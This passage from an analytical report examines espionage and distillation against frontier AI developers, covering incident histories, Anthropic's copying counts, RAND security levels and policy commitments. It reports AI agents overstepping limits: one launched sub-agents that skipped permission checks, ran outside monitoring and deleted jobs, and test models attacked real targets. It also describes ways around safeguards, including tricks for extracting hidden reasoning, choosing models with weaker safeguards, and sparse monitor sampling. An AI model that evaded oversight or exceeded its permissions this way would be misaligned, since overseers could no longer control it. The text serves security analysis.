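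If effort against the leader falls from 100 to 60 when the rival catches up, while effort against the comparison company falls from 50 to 40, the estimated effect of being the sole leader is 30. The other 10 probably reflects a general decline in attacks. The leader is much the same company in both periods, so its size and fame distort the estimate less than they would in a comparison between companies.

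How far the thief lags behind the leader must also stay the same, or the test would again fail to separate the two explanations. Anthropic's lead in hacking ability in 2026 came close to meeting this condition, because OpenAI caught up while the best open-weight models were still well behind. But the lead was short, and a state could have broken in before it began. A second test would cover the opposite case, where an open-weight model catches up while one company still leads its commercial rivals. If the lag matters more than the number of leaders, spying effort should fall further in the second case.

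Other industries could provide longer periods of sole leadership, for example where one company was the only maker of a product until a second began making it. But successful attacks are too rare to be a useful measure. If a company's normal chance of a recorded attack is 0.32% a year and being the sole leader doubles it, a simple comparison of the two rates would need about 7,300 company-years of sole leadership, and as many without it, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

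Attempts are more common than successes, so a study that counted them would need fewer companies. The data would have to come from a source that observes all the companies in the same way, such as a shared email or cloud provider. The provider would also need to separate skilled operations from automated password guessing, because only skilled operations force a state to choose between targets. The study would still miss the recruitment of insiders, which was the Stasi's main method.

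## The record of attempts against AI developers

If states concentrate on whichever developer is ahead, attempts to break into AI companies should have shifted as the lead changed hands. Very few attempts are public. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed theft of a frontier model's weights up to December 2025, and none seems to have become public in the year since. It notes other breaches at leading AI companies, including one of Microsoft's email systems. But Microsoft also runs email for governments and large companies, so those intruders may have had no interest in AI.

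That leaves a handful of incidents over about four years, and much better figures on distillation, which mostly uses access that developers sell.

### Known incidents

The earliest case involves Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google. From 2022 to 2023 he copied confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centres to a personal account, while secretly working with two Chinese technology companies. A US jury convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets in January 2026. Economic espionage means stealing secrets with the intention or knowledge that a foreign government will benefit, so the verdict doesn't imply that the Chinese government asked him to do it. The case tells us little about how a state chooses between companies, because Ding took files he could access through his job and Google was one of several leading developers at the time.

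Early in 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details of its technology from staff discussions. The New York Times first reported the breach in July 2024 and said the hacker had not reached the systems where OpenAI builds its models. OpenAI's executives believed the hacker was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government, and they did not tell the public or the FBI. OpenAI was arguably the sole leader in general ability that year, since GPT-4, released in March, had no clear equal for most of the following twelve months. If the executives were right, the only known intrusion from that period was not the work of a state.

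Two reports of phishing followed in 2024. In May, the security company Proofpoint described emails aimed at AI experts at a single American company, which it did not name. According to Axios' *Artificial intelligence experts are under cyberattack* (2024), the senders pretended to be users having trouble with an AI tool and attached a file containing malware. Axios noted that phishing is rarely so narrowly targeted. In October, OpenAI disclosed that SweetSpecter, a group with apparent ties to China, had emailed OpenAI staff earlier in the year while posing as a ChatGPT user. Fortune (2024) reported that the attachments would have let the group take screenshots and copy data, but that the attempt failed.

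The two descriptions are similar enough that they may concern the same campaign. If so, a group perhaps working for the Chinese state singled out a few people at OpenAI, the best-known developer, when Anthropic and Google had models close to OpenAI's. That would be some evidence that a developer's fame attracts hacking attempts even without a large lead. However, other developers may have received similar emails without noticing or announcing it.

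Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thought in early 2025 that spies were already after his company's methods. At a Council on Foreign Relations event, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, he said that some algorithmic secrets worth $100 million are a few lines of code, that he was sure people were trying to steal them, and that "they may be succeeding". He mentioned no specific incident, and he was asking for more government help with security. He also said that until recently three to five companies had been able to build frontier models, so he evidently thought a developer could be worth spying on without being the sole leader.

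In 2026, hackers stole and auctioned data from Mercor, a company that supplies training data to both OpenAI and Anthropic. CAIS, a US organisation that works on AI risk, describes the theft as part of a wave of attacks on the AI industry's software. Google linked one of the largest attacks in the wave to North Korea, but the Mercor hackers seem to have wanted money, since they auctioned the data. The break-in exposed information about both developers, so having a rival did not protect either of them from it.

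The stolen data soon helped other people gain access to Claude Mythos Preview, which was meant only for selected organisations. SiliconANGLE (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that a small group from a private online forum was using the model on 7 April, the day Anthropic announced it. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor. According to Fortune (2026), the group used this member's access and guessed the model's location from what the Mercor hackers had learned about Anthropic's past practices. Two weeks later the group still had access, though it was reportedly not using the model for hacking. Anthropic said it was investigating and had no evidence that the access had gone beyond the contractor's systems or affected its own core systems, according to The Next Web.

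| Date | Target | Who was responsible | Target's position at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022–2023 | Google | An employee working with two Chinese companies | One of several leaders |
| Early 2023 | OpenAI | Unknown, probably a private individual | Arguably the sole leader |
| 2024 | An unnamed US company | Unknown | Unknown |
| 2024 | OpenAI | A group with apparent ties to China, perhaps a state one | One of several near-peers |
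| 2026 | Mercor | Probably criminals | Supplier to two leaders |
| April 2026 | Anthropic | Members of a private online forum | Possibly the sole leader in hacking ability |

At most one of these cases looks like the work of an intelligence service, or two if the phishing reports describe separate campaigns. The only such attempt on a named developer came when that developer had close rivals. The two incidents at developers that may have been sole leaders apparently involved private individuals. These cases are too few to count as evidence against the effort claim, especially since intelligence services are better than forum members at hiding their successes.

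### Who has been copying whom

There is far more data on distillation, because a copier has to send the other company's model many questions or tasks. Anthropic does not sell access to its Claude models in China, so Chinese companies go through resellers, known as transfer stations, that open accounts with false identities and stolen payment cards or access keys. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) describes one reseller network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and replaced accounts as Anthropic banned them.

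The copiers especially want a model's reasoning, the text it produces before it answers, because it is useful for training another model to reason. Claude hides the full text and returns a coded reference to it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes how DeepSeek and Moonshot got around this by saving the reference, opening a new session, and getting Claude to turn it back into text. Another company tested over 12,000 requests, each with a different trick for extracting the reasoning, then used the successful tricks in a larger campaign. These methods are closer to hacking than ordinary chatbot use is, but they don't involve breaking into the developer's systems.

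The same month, the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI published the US government's most detailed public account, a joint advisory titled *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The agencies accused six Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens (words or parts of words) from Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok.

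| Company | Period | Models copied include |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Late 2024 to mid-2025 | Claude, GPT, Gemini, Grok |
| Moonshot | From mid-2025 | Claude, GPT, Gemini, Grok |
| Alibaba | Late 2025 | Claude, GPT |
| MiniMax | Late 2025 | Claude, Gemini |
| StepFun | Late 2025 to early 2026 | Claude, GPT |
| Z.ai | By mid-2026 | Claude, GPT |

The dates are rough. For example, the agencies include GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek copied by mid-2025, but OpenAI did not release it until that August.

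All six companies copied Claude, at least five also copied GPT models, and none relied on a single developer. The agencies write that the companies try to take the best abilities of each American model, which would explain why they use several. They also write that the companies spread their requests over many providers and routes so that nobody sees the whole pattern. Some of the spreading may therefore be meant to hide the copying, in which case it would happen even if one model were better than all the others.

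Copiers don't use only the best models, either. Moonshot's list includes GPT-3, released in 2020, and gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download. An old or small model may be cheaper and good enough to produce simple training examples.

The agencies think the campaigns happened "likely with Chinese government awareness", which is a much weaker claim than saying the government ordered or paid for them. They attribute the campaigns to companies, which want better products, whereas the effort claim is about states. A government that knows its companies are copying American models may decide it needs fewer spies inside American developers, or it may use both methods.

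### Anthropic's counts

Only Anthropic has published detailed counts. In February it reported that three companies had made more than 16 million exchanges (each a request and its answer) through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In June it wrote to US senators about Alibaba, according to ThreatCluster's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Largest AI Distillation Attack to Date* (2026). The September figures cover five companies over different periods. The daily averages in the table are each count divided by the length of its period.

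| Company | Period | Exchanges with Claude | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | Reported February 2026 | 13 million | Unknown |
| Moonshot | Reported February 2026 | 3.4 million | Unknown |
| DeepSeek | Reported February 2026 | 150,000 | Unknown |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 20,000 |
| Alibaba | 22 April to 5 June | 29 million | 640,000 |
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | 1.6 million |
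| Moonshot | May to July | 23 million | 250,000 |
| Z.ai | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 860,000 |

The two Alibaba counts overlap, but even if all 29 million exchanges in the earlier count took place after the end of April, at least 122 million must have taken place between 6 June and the end of July. That is about 2.2 million a day, more than three times the earlier rate. DeepSeek's count for two weeks in July is 80 times its February total.

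Some of this growth is probably real, since Anthropic saw Alibaba's traffic peak at nearly 3 million exchanges a day. But Anthropic also improved its detection during the year and began tracing groups of accounts to particular organisations instead of banning accounts one by one. It may have traced traffic to Alibaba in September that it could not have traced in June. The resellers make attribution harder, because some of the accounts Alibaba used also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi.

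The number of exchanges is also a poor measure of how much a company copied. Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude and returned Claude's answers as their own models' work, so these exchanges served customers as well as supplying training data. Z.ai used most of its exchanges to clean up reasoning it had already extracted, and Alibaba used Claude to help build its software for training models. SenseTime bought some of its transcripts from data vendors, so a count of its own requests would miss part of its copying.

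Anthropic supports chip export controls, so it has an interest in how people read these figures. It argues that distillation makes the controls look less effective than they are. The advisory supports Anthropic's general account, and Just Security reports that three leading US developers disclosed extraction attacks in February. OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its restrictions. But without counts from OpenAI or Google, outsiders cannot tell whether Claude was copied more than GPT or Gemini.

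### How quickly copiers switch

Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still active. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. This is the best evidence that copiers follow capability, but it comes from one campaign, and Anthropic does not name the new model. Switching between models from the same developer is also very easy, since the copier may need to change little more than the model's name in its requests. The switch therefore doesn't show that MiniMax would have left Anthropic if OpenAI or Google had released a better model.

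Moonshot also seems to have been quick. The agencies report that it used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Fable 5 came out in June 2026, and government testers had assessed Kimi K3 by the end of July, so Moonshot probably had only a few weeks to use the data.

Before it released GLM-5.3, Z.ai set out to copy the hacking abilities of leading American models, starting with Fable 5, Anthropic's best generally available model. Fable's safeguards made this difficult, so Z.ai gave up on it and turned to another American developer's top model for solutions to hacking exercises. It used the older Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade them. Anthropic says Z.ai's employees chose these models specifically because they thought the safeguards were weaker. Anthropic does not name the other developer, but the agencies report that Z.ai had copied billions of tokens from GPT-5.5,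 which suggests it was OpenAI.

This resembles the case in the contest model where the leader has a competitor that is slightly behind but much easier to copy. Near-peers did draw effort away from Anthropic, because Z.ai could turn to another developer's model. But Z.ai still got solutions from a frontier model. If the aim was to keep these abilities from Chinese developers, the outcome was better for Anthropic than for the United States.

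The biggest campaign, Alibaba's, concentrated on Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 rather than the best model, even though its traffic was heaviest after Fable 5 came out. Alibaba may have built its extraction methods around those two models, or found them good enough. Either way, ease of copying seems to matter alongside capability.

### The Mythos period as a test

From April to July 2026, Anthropic had models that were unusually good at hacking, first Mythos Preview and then its successor Mythos 5, and for some of that time they may have had no equal. If being the sole leader attracts intrusion attempts, attempts against Anthropic should have increased from April, compared with both earlier months and attempts against OpenAI, and then eased as OpenAI caught up.

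No public report seems to describe a state breaking into Anthropic in those months, or trying to. The only known incident is the forum group's access to Mythos Preview. The group gained access on the day of the announcement, which suggests that the publicity attracted them, and OpenAI had announced nothing comparable that day. But they could only use the model, not copy its weights, and their behaviour is a poor guide to a state's. A foreign service with someone at the same contractor could have done the same thing undetected, which is more worrying for Anthropic.

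Silence about state intrusions is weak evidence in any case. Leaving Microsoft aside, about one suspected state attempt on a named frontier developer became public between 2023 and 2025, namely SweetSpecter's. At that rate, four months should produce 0.11 public cases on average. The chance of hearing of none is then

e^(−0.11) ≈ 90%

If attempts had risen tenfold in April and the same share of them had become public as before, the chance of hearing of none would still have been about 33%. Disclosure is also slow. OpenAI's breach of early 2023 took more than a year to become public, so an intrusion at Anthropic in May 2026 could easily still be secret.

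Other evidence from the period isn't specific to Anthropic. CrowdStrike, a security company, reported on 9 June that groups linked to China carried out more than 58% of state-sponsored targeted intrusions against technology companies, according to eWeek's *CrowdStrike Report Flags China-Linked Espionage Risk to AI IP*. The Washington Times (2026) quotes the company as saying that these groups are escalating espionage to steal AI capabilities that China cannot build fast enough. The 58% figure is a share, so it would stay the same if every country's attacks doubled. It covers technology companies in general, not just AI developers, and because the report came out in early June, most of the attacks it covers probably happened before Mythos. CrowdStrike also sells protection against such attacks.

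Distillation of Claude grew over these months, but Anthropic saw no attempts to distil Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, most likely because ordinary customers could not get access to either model. Fake customer accounts would not have helped copiers reach them. The growth was in copying models already on general sale, several of which had close rivals, so it is not evidence that Anthropic attracted more effort because of its models' lead in hacking ability.

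Anthropic's September report also describes a group, active around this time, whose targets and methods are consistent with Russian state espionage. The group had been using Claude to run much of its hacking, so Anthropic could see its plans. When security software detected the group's malware, AI agents rewrote the malware until it was no longer detected. Anthropic counted more than 20 targets, mainly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, including ministries, embassies, think tanks and defence companies. It mentions no AI developer among them, but the group did steal the software development kit for a drone's vision system and spent several days taking it apart.

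This group apparently cared more about the war in Ukraine than about stealing frontier AI, and the version of Claude it already had access to was good enough for much of its work. This evidence is limited because hackers would be unwise to use Claude to plan a break-in at Anthropic. Russia also has other intelligence units, and China has a stronger interest in building its own frontier models.

The clearest sign of official Chinese interest in Mythos came after the period had ended. In September, Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, named Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking ability, in an article on AI risks for the journal of China's internet regulator (Martin, 2026, *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*). Chen thought such models made attacks on China's critical infrastructure much cheaper and easier,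 but did not allege that anyone had used either model against China.

Chen's ministry both conducts espionage and defends against it. US prosecutors say it backed the two hackers accused of targeting vaccine companies in 2020. Chen's statement shows that the ministry's leadership knew of both models by September and considered them important. OpenAI had caught up with Anthropic on key hacking benchmarks by then, so it is not surprising that he named both companies. A statement from May naming only Mythos would have been better evidence that a sole leader gets special attention. Chen was also describing models that might be used against China, which does not mean his ministry was trying to steal them.

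### Three ways to read the record

Capability seems to attract copiers only where they can access it fairly easily. MiniMax's switch, Moonshot's quick use of Fable 5, Z.ai's decision to start with Fable, and the copying of Claude by all six companies in the advisory fit the idea that effort follows capability. But the same companies also copied old models, and the largest campaign stayed with Opus.

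The distillation data fit better with copiers spreading their effort across all the leaders. Four American developers appear in the advisory, and the same copiers often targeted several of them. MiniMax set up its own reselling service through a shell company and offered only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. Copiers have reason to target more than one model, because adding a second takes little extra effort and it may be better at some tasks. This matches the case in the contest model where a second theft also has value and having near-peers does little to protect a developer.

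The third reading is that the record mostly shows which developers look for attacks and disclose them. This is clearly true of the counts, nearly all of which come from one company. Anthropic's February figures made MiniMax look like the main copier of Claude. By September the main copier appeared to be Alibaba, which was missing from the February figures even though the agencies date its copying to late 2025. One developer's view of its own traffic changed this much in seven months, so it can't usefully be compared with another developer's silence. The record contains only a few intrusions, and most became public through the victim or a leak, so disclosure probably explains more of their pattern than the attackers' choices do.

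Better distillation counts would not settle whether states disproportionately target the leader. A company can copy a model with money, fake accounts and a few engineers, whereas an intelligence service that wants the weights needs skilled hackers or a well-placed insider, who are scarce enough that it has to choose between targets. The model a state has most reason to steal could even be one that nobody is trying to distil, because its developer gives access only to a few partners, as Anthropic does with Mythos Preview.

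## How well the leading developers are defended

A sole leader could cope with extra attention from foreign states if its defences were good enough. In the contest model, the defences only had to grow as fast as the attackers' budget, provided they started at a level that made theft unlikely. The leading developers seem to be well short of that level.

### Current ratings

The Financial Times reported on 4 December 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below SL3, citing two people familiar with the matter. Reuters could not independently verify the report, according to The Jerusalem Post's *China-tied hackers use AI tool in CIA, FBI breaches*. Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies' security, told the newspaper that neither was fully at SL3. Faisal also reports Anthropic's reply that RAND made the assessments without access to the company's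 internal systems.

Anthropic's objection is fair, but it doesn't show that the rating is too low. Outside assessors can miss a company's secret controls, but they can also miss weaknesses that only its staff know about. The rating hardly matters for attacks by states, because Anthropic doesn't claim it can stop them. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's account of the company's report, explains that Anthropic designed its protections against cybercriminals, hacktivists and corporate spies. Anthropic treats sophisticated insiders as out of scope, along with states that combine several previously unknown software flaws.

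Anthropic adds that no frontier developer currently meets this higher bar. It can't inspect its competitors' systems and has an interest in not looking worse than they do, but attacksurfaceai's *Closing the AI Security Gap* also puts the security of frontier AI companies at roughly SL3.

Leaving out sophisticated insiders may be one reason for a rating just below SL3, since RAND's third class of attacker includes insiders as well as crime syndicates. The exclusion may also cover people outside Anthropic. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argued that a developer's weights are at most as safe as the cloud companies that hold them, and that Anthropic's promise to resist corporate spies had to include spies at those companies. Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company had since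 excluded sophisticated insiders from the promise. The post's author took this to mean that Anthropic counts executives at its cloud providers as sophisticated insiders. If so, Anthropic answered the objection by narrowing its promise, which did not make the weights any safer.

Using several cloud companies makes this worse. If a state has a 5% chance of getting the weights from any one provider, and the chances are independent, four providers give it a chance of

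1 − 0.95⁴ ≈ 19%

A sole leader with copies of its best model in four places therefore has much the same security problem as a country with four developers of nearly equal ability. Anthropic expects the problem to grow because it keeps adding computing power from providers whose security varies. A sole leader with many customers would need a lot of computing power, and might have to accept it from any provider that had it.

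Anthropic's protections also haven't moved to a higher standard as its models have improved. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, was the first model it released under its AI Safety Level 3 standard, according to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), and the same standard applied 15 months later. If AI hacking ability doubles every four months, as the British government assessment suggested, the best models became about 13 times better at hacking in that time. Anthropic may have strengthened individual controls without changing the standard, but it has not extended its promise to cover stronger attackers as its models have become more worth stealing. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi objects to this and worries especially about the theft of "Model 2", whose existence Anthropic disclosed in the August report.

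The report also describes security failures that did not take a state to exploit. In one, which is probably the forum group's use of Mythos Preview, contractors at data-labelling companies obtained a key in April 2026 that gave them access for about two weeks. Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it, and the contractors did not reach the weights. A foreign intelligence service with the same key would have had the same two weeks of access.

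In another case, an employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents that skipped permission checks and ran outside Anthropic's monitoring. Anthropic found out only because one of them deleted a large number of other jobs, a sign that an agent quietly copying something would not have left.

### What SL4 and SL5 would take

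In RAND's 2024 report, Nevo, Karpur and colleagues recommend keeping all copies of the weights on a few closely monitored systems and reducing the number of people who can access them. They also recommend that developers run insider-threat programmes, hire outside teams to test their defences, and use confidential computing, which protects data inside a chip while the chip processes it. A company can start on most of these measures immediately.

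SL5 depends on things that a company couldn't simply buy in 2024:

- hardware that holds the weights and lets out only the model's answers
- physical limits on how much data can leave the machines that hold the weights
- completely isolated networks for training and research.

RAND thought these defences might take about five years to develop and deploy, or until roughly 2029 if work had started immediately.

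Limits on outgoing data work because weights are so large. Using Dean's figure of 2 terabytes, copying the full weights out would take 23 days at 1 megabyte a second. At 10 kilobytes a second it would take more than six years, and the weights would be out of date long before the thief had all of them.

A limit on outgoing data also restricts how many customers a developer can serve at once. If each user receives about 200 characters of text a second, a limit of 10 kilobytes a second is enough for 50 simultaneous users, which might suit a small research team. A million simultaneous users need 200 megabytes a second, and at that rate 2 terabytes can leave in less than three hours. A developer can slow theft through any one group of machines by giving each group its own limit, but it then has to secure and monitor every group.

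A model that only a few researchers use is much easier to protect than a commercial product. This could help a sole leader, which can keep its best model in-house because customers have no better alternative. Near-peers competing for the same customers have less freedom to do this. However, withholding a model from sale also makes it more valuable to steal.

These defenses don't protect algorithmic insights very well. Dean thinks a kilobyte a month would cover a useful share of a developer's secrets, and a kilobyte would pass through the strictest limit above in a tenth of a second. To protect its methods, a developer has to control who knows what. This slows research more than any other security measure, because researchers who can't read each other's code or discuss results will repeat work and miss ideas. A developer could plausibly reach SL5 for its weights and still lose its methods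 to one well-placed employee.

Anthropic already has some of the simpler controls. ai.rud.is lists ten, including limits on outgoing data, two-person approval for access to the weights, and hourly re-authentication for staff with special cloud privileges. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, has more ambitious plans for when AI can do the work of the company's research staff. Anthropic would then keep central logs of all its critical AI development and use AI to search them for threats, including suspicious behaviour by employees. The policy also recommends that by then nobody in the industry, including chief executives, should be able to get around the rules on using the most capable models.

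Such changes take time that a sole leader may not have. War on the Rocks (2025) points out that secure data centres and supply chains take years to build, while models improve in months. A lead as short as Anthropic's in hacking ability would end before a new data centre could be finished. Developers therefore have to start building years earlier, before they know which of them will lead. Every developer with a chance of leading should already be building the extra security that a sole leader needs.

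The main way for a developer to get more time for security work is to slow down. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Its lead in general ability was about ten weeks at most, so the delay was a large part of that lead. Six weeks is too short for the hardest parts of SL5, but long enough to remove access that people don't need or to fix known weaknesses. The delay is evidence that a developer can put security ahead of speed while it still has close competitors.

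### Whether money is the obstacle

RAND's scale gives a budget for each class of attack but not for the defence against it. An OC5 operation costs up to $1 billion over several years, or about $250 million a year if it lasts four. By the contest model, the developer would have to spend roughly nine times as much, or $2.25 billion a year, to hold the thief's chance of success at 10%.

A security budget of $2.25 billion a year would be 4.5% of revenue for a company with annual revenue of $50 billion. That is a very large security budget, but the biggest AI developers could pay it. Holding the attacker's chance of success at 1% would take 99 times the attacker's spending, which is almost $25 billion a year, or about half the company's revenue. No company would spend that much on security voluntarily.

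Both figures may be too low. RAND's budget leaves out a state's existing resources, which could easily be worth more than the operation. A sole leader may also face several states at once. If three states each have a 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 27%. On the other hand, the model treats a dollar spent on defence as equal to a dollar spent on attack, which may be wrong. A physical limit on outgoing data, for example, might cost little and defeat a very expensive operation.

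On these numbers, lack of money doesn't explain why the leading developers are at SL3. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, sees a mismatch between the risks AI companies describe and what they spend on security, according to Faisal. She thinks they could do much more and that the government should require them to. This fits the earlier result that a developer, sole leader or not, spends too little when most of the harm from a theft falls on others.

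The harder constraints are time and help from government. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a summary of Anthropic's explanation for rewriting its policy in February 2026, cites RAND's judgement that strong protection against states is "currently not possible" and would require help from national security agencies. RAND made that judgement about SL5, so it is a good reason for a company not to promise SL5 on its own, but it doesn't explain why a company would still be below SL4.

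Government help has limits too. On the same day as the Financial Times story, the New York Times reported that hackers with suspected ties to China had broken into several US agencies, including sensitive networks used by the CIA and FBI. Reuters couldn't verify this report either. If it is accurate, well-funded organisations with decades of experience of foreign spies still failed to keep the hackers out. Government protection would probably make an AI developer safer than it is now, but hackers could still get in.

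Hacking activity is also increasing, whoever leads in AI. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models Is a National Security Priority* cites a CrowdStrike finding that China-related hacking activity rose by 150% in 2024. The figure covers many industries and measures activity rather than spending. But if a developer's share of that activity stayed the same, it faced two and a half times as much as the year before, even if it hadn't moved ahead of its competitors.

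### When both sides have AI

AI changes how much each side gets for its money. Suppose AI makes every dollar of attack count as k dollars and every dollar of defence count as j dollars. The chance of theft becomes

p = ka/(ka + jd)

and if the state again spends whatever is best for it, its chance of success is

p = 1 − √(jd/(kM))

The table uses the earlier example, with a prize of 400 and a defence budget of 100.

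| Effect of AI | Attack spending | Chance of theft |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 50% |
| Attack twice as effective | 91 | 65% |
| Both twice as effective | 100 | 50% |
| Defence twice as effective, attack 1.5 times | 98 | 42% |

The state's spending hardly changes from row to row, but its chance of success ranges from 42% to 65%. When only the attacker benefits from AI, spending falls while the danger rises. A developer therefore needs to base its defenses on what attackers can do rather than how much they spend, because their capabilities can grow without any increase in their budget.

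Attackers are getting more capable. Rescorla (2026) writes in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* that models can already mount sophisticated attacks. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) describes freely available software that connects AI agents into a team and automates each stage of an attack. Both state services and lone individuals use such tools. The hackers in the New York Times report apparently used an AI tool called Artex, which let them attack many organisations in quick succession.

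The effort claim assumes that states have to choose between targets, which they do partly because skilled hackers are scarce. If AI agents do most of the hacking, a state can run a serious operation against every frontier developer at once, as it could with password guessing against the vaccine companies. A sole leader would then gain less security from losing its lead, because its near-peers would no longer draw much effort away from it.

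Defenders get the same AI tools as attackers, and sometimes get them first. *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT* (Rao, 2026) reports that one frontier developer's model found a way into another's product. The break-in was part of a bug-hunting programme, in which outsiders look for weaknesses so that a company can fix them. A spy with the same model could have exploited the weakness instead.

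Being first helps a developer's defense a lot, because it can search its own software for flaws with an unreleased model that is better than any tool outsiders have. If foreign hackers depend on open-weight models that are six months behind, the developer has about six months to find and fix flaws before those hackers can find them. In the formal model, this lowers k relative to j. A thief that is further behind has more to gain from stealing but worse tools to do it with. If the prize doubles while the attacker's tools become half as effective relative to the defender's, the chance of theft stays the same.

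That advantage is limited because finding a flaw helps only once somebody fixes it, and a developer depends on software, chips and data centres that other companies maintain. AI that searches code also doesn't protect against a bribed employee. In *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (Johnson, 2026), security experts argue that established controls can largely contain AI-driven hacking. They are probably right about most organisations, which could stop many attacks by adopting measures they already know they need. Established controls are less reassuring for a developer that already has them in place and faces a top-priority operation.

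AI agents are also a new kind of insider. ai.rud.is describes a July 2026 test in which Britain's AISI ran one hacking challenge 122 times, using frontier models with internet access and some safeguards removed. In ten runs, the models acted against real targets outside the exercise. The same kinds of agent now do much of the work inside AI companies, where they may have access to valuable systems.

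Anthropic monitors its agents, but unevenly. It checks some kinds of internal traffic completely and others at rates as low as 0.2% or less. If an intruder misused an agent for 100 exchanges in traffic that Anthropic samples at 0.2%, the chance that the monitor would see even one of them is

1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰ ≈ 18%

At that sampling rate, the monitor has an 86% chance of checking at least one exchange in a campaign of 1,000. It can catch long campaigns but will miss most short ones, even if it correctly identifies every attack it checks. Checking every exchange would take more computing power, which is one reason that better AI doesn't automatically mean better defence.

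Some security measures also increase the reward for theft. Anthropic expects its weights to become more tempting as it checks customers' identities more strictly and makes distillation harder, because each measure closes an easier route to the same abilities. In the contest model, this raises M. The same would happen to any developer that closed those routes if its rivals closed them too. If only one developer did, copiers could go elsewhere, as Z.ai did when Fable's safeguards hindered it.

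### Policies that depend on rivals

Anthropic's original policy promised to pause development if the company couldn't put adequate protections in place before reaching the next capability level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced that approach with one that separates what it will do regardless of other companies from what it recommends for the whole industry. It will at least maintain its current protections. Security of roughly SL4 is only an industry-wide recommendation, for models that could replace scarce weapons experts or automate AI research, and Anthropic writes of such recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

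Its reasoning is that the world's risk depends on every developer. If one paused to improve its protections while the others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development. The contest model supports this for theft. The table below again uses a prize of 400 and starts each company with a defence of 100.

| Who has the best model | Who doubles its defence | Chance of at least one theft before | After |
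|---|---|---|---|
| Sole leader | The leader | 50% | 29% |
| Three near-peers | One of them | 65% | 60% |
| Three near-peers | All of them | 65% | 41% |

When one of three near-peers doubles its defence, the attacking state leaves that company alone and raises its effort against each of the other two from 41 to 59, so the country is only slightly safer. If all three double their defences, the improvement is almost five times as large. A sole leader doesn't have this problem, because there is no equally good model for the state to steal instead.

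The other two leading developers have also tied their protections to what rivals do. In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind presented its security levels as recommendations to the industry and wrote that its own adoption might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. Under its April 2025 Preparedness Framework, OpenAI could relax its own requirements if a rival released an equally dangerous system without comparable safeguards, but only if doing so didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

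However, each company may wait for the others to move to SL4 first, in which case all three could stay at SL3 indefinitely while agreeing that SL4 is needed. Companies also keep the details of their security confidential for good reasons, so one that moved first would have trouble proving it to the others. Anthropic hopes that publishing its goals and progress will help, and its policy calls for outside bodies to judge developers' safety cases. Regulation would solve the problem more directly, which is presumably why Neuberger wants the government to require better security.

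Companies also have less reason to wait for others on security than on other precautions. Refusing to train a dangerous model gains a company little if a rival trains it anyway, but securing its weights protects its lead and, in the theoretical model, sends the thief to another company. The reason to hold back is that security can slow research, so companies should not have to wait for anyone before adopting measures that hardly slow it.

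Anthropic's policy contains one commitment for a sole leader. It applies if Anthropic has, or will soon have, a model that can automate AI research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Anthropic would then delay development and deployment as needed until it either had a strong argument that it had contained catastrophic risk, along the lines of its industry-wide recommendations, or no longer believed it had a significant lead.

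Under this commitment, a sole leader would have to use its lead to become more secure, which would help it withstand attackers' growing budgets. The commitment also removes the main excuse for weak security, since a company that is well ahead can't argue that stopping would only let others pass it. But the conditions are narrow. Anthropic's lead in hacking ability in 2026 would not have met them, because the commitment concerns automated research. Anthropic also admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether the conditions are met. A competitor's best model may be secret, and a cautious company would hesitate to claim clear evidence about it.

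The promise also ends if Anthropic loses its lead over commercial rivals, but the danger of theft depends mainly on its lead over the would-be thief. If a competitor caught up after four months, Anthropic could resume before it had finished improving its security, even though a foreign state might still be a year behind and have just as much reason to steal the model.

SL4 may be too low for that situation anyway. Anthropic wants developers of such models to ensure that theft would not help even top-tier states cause catastrophic harm, and thinks this would likely require roughly SL4 security. If the effort claim is right, a sole leader with a model that automates AI research is the kind of target that would draw a top-priority operation, which only SL5 is meant to stop. Anthropic plans ambitious research into protection against the best-resourced attackers, but it has not promised to reach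 SL5 before it trains such a model.

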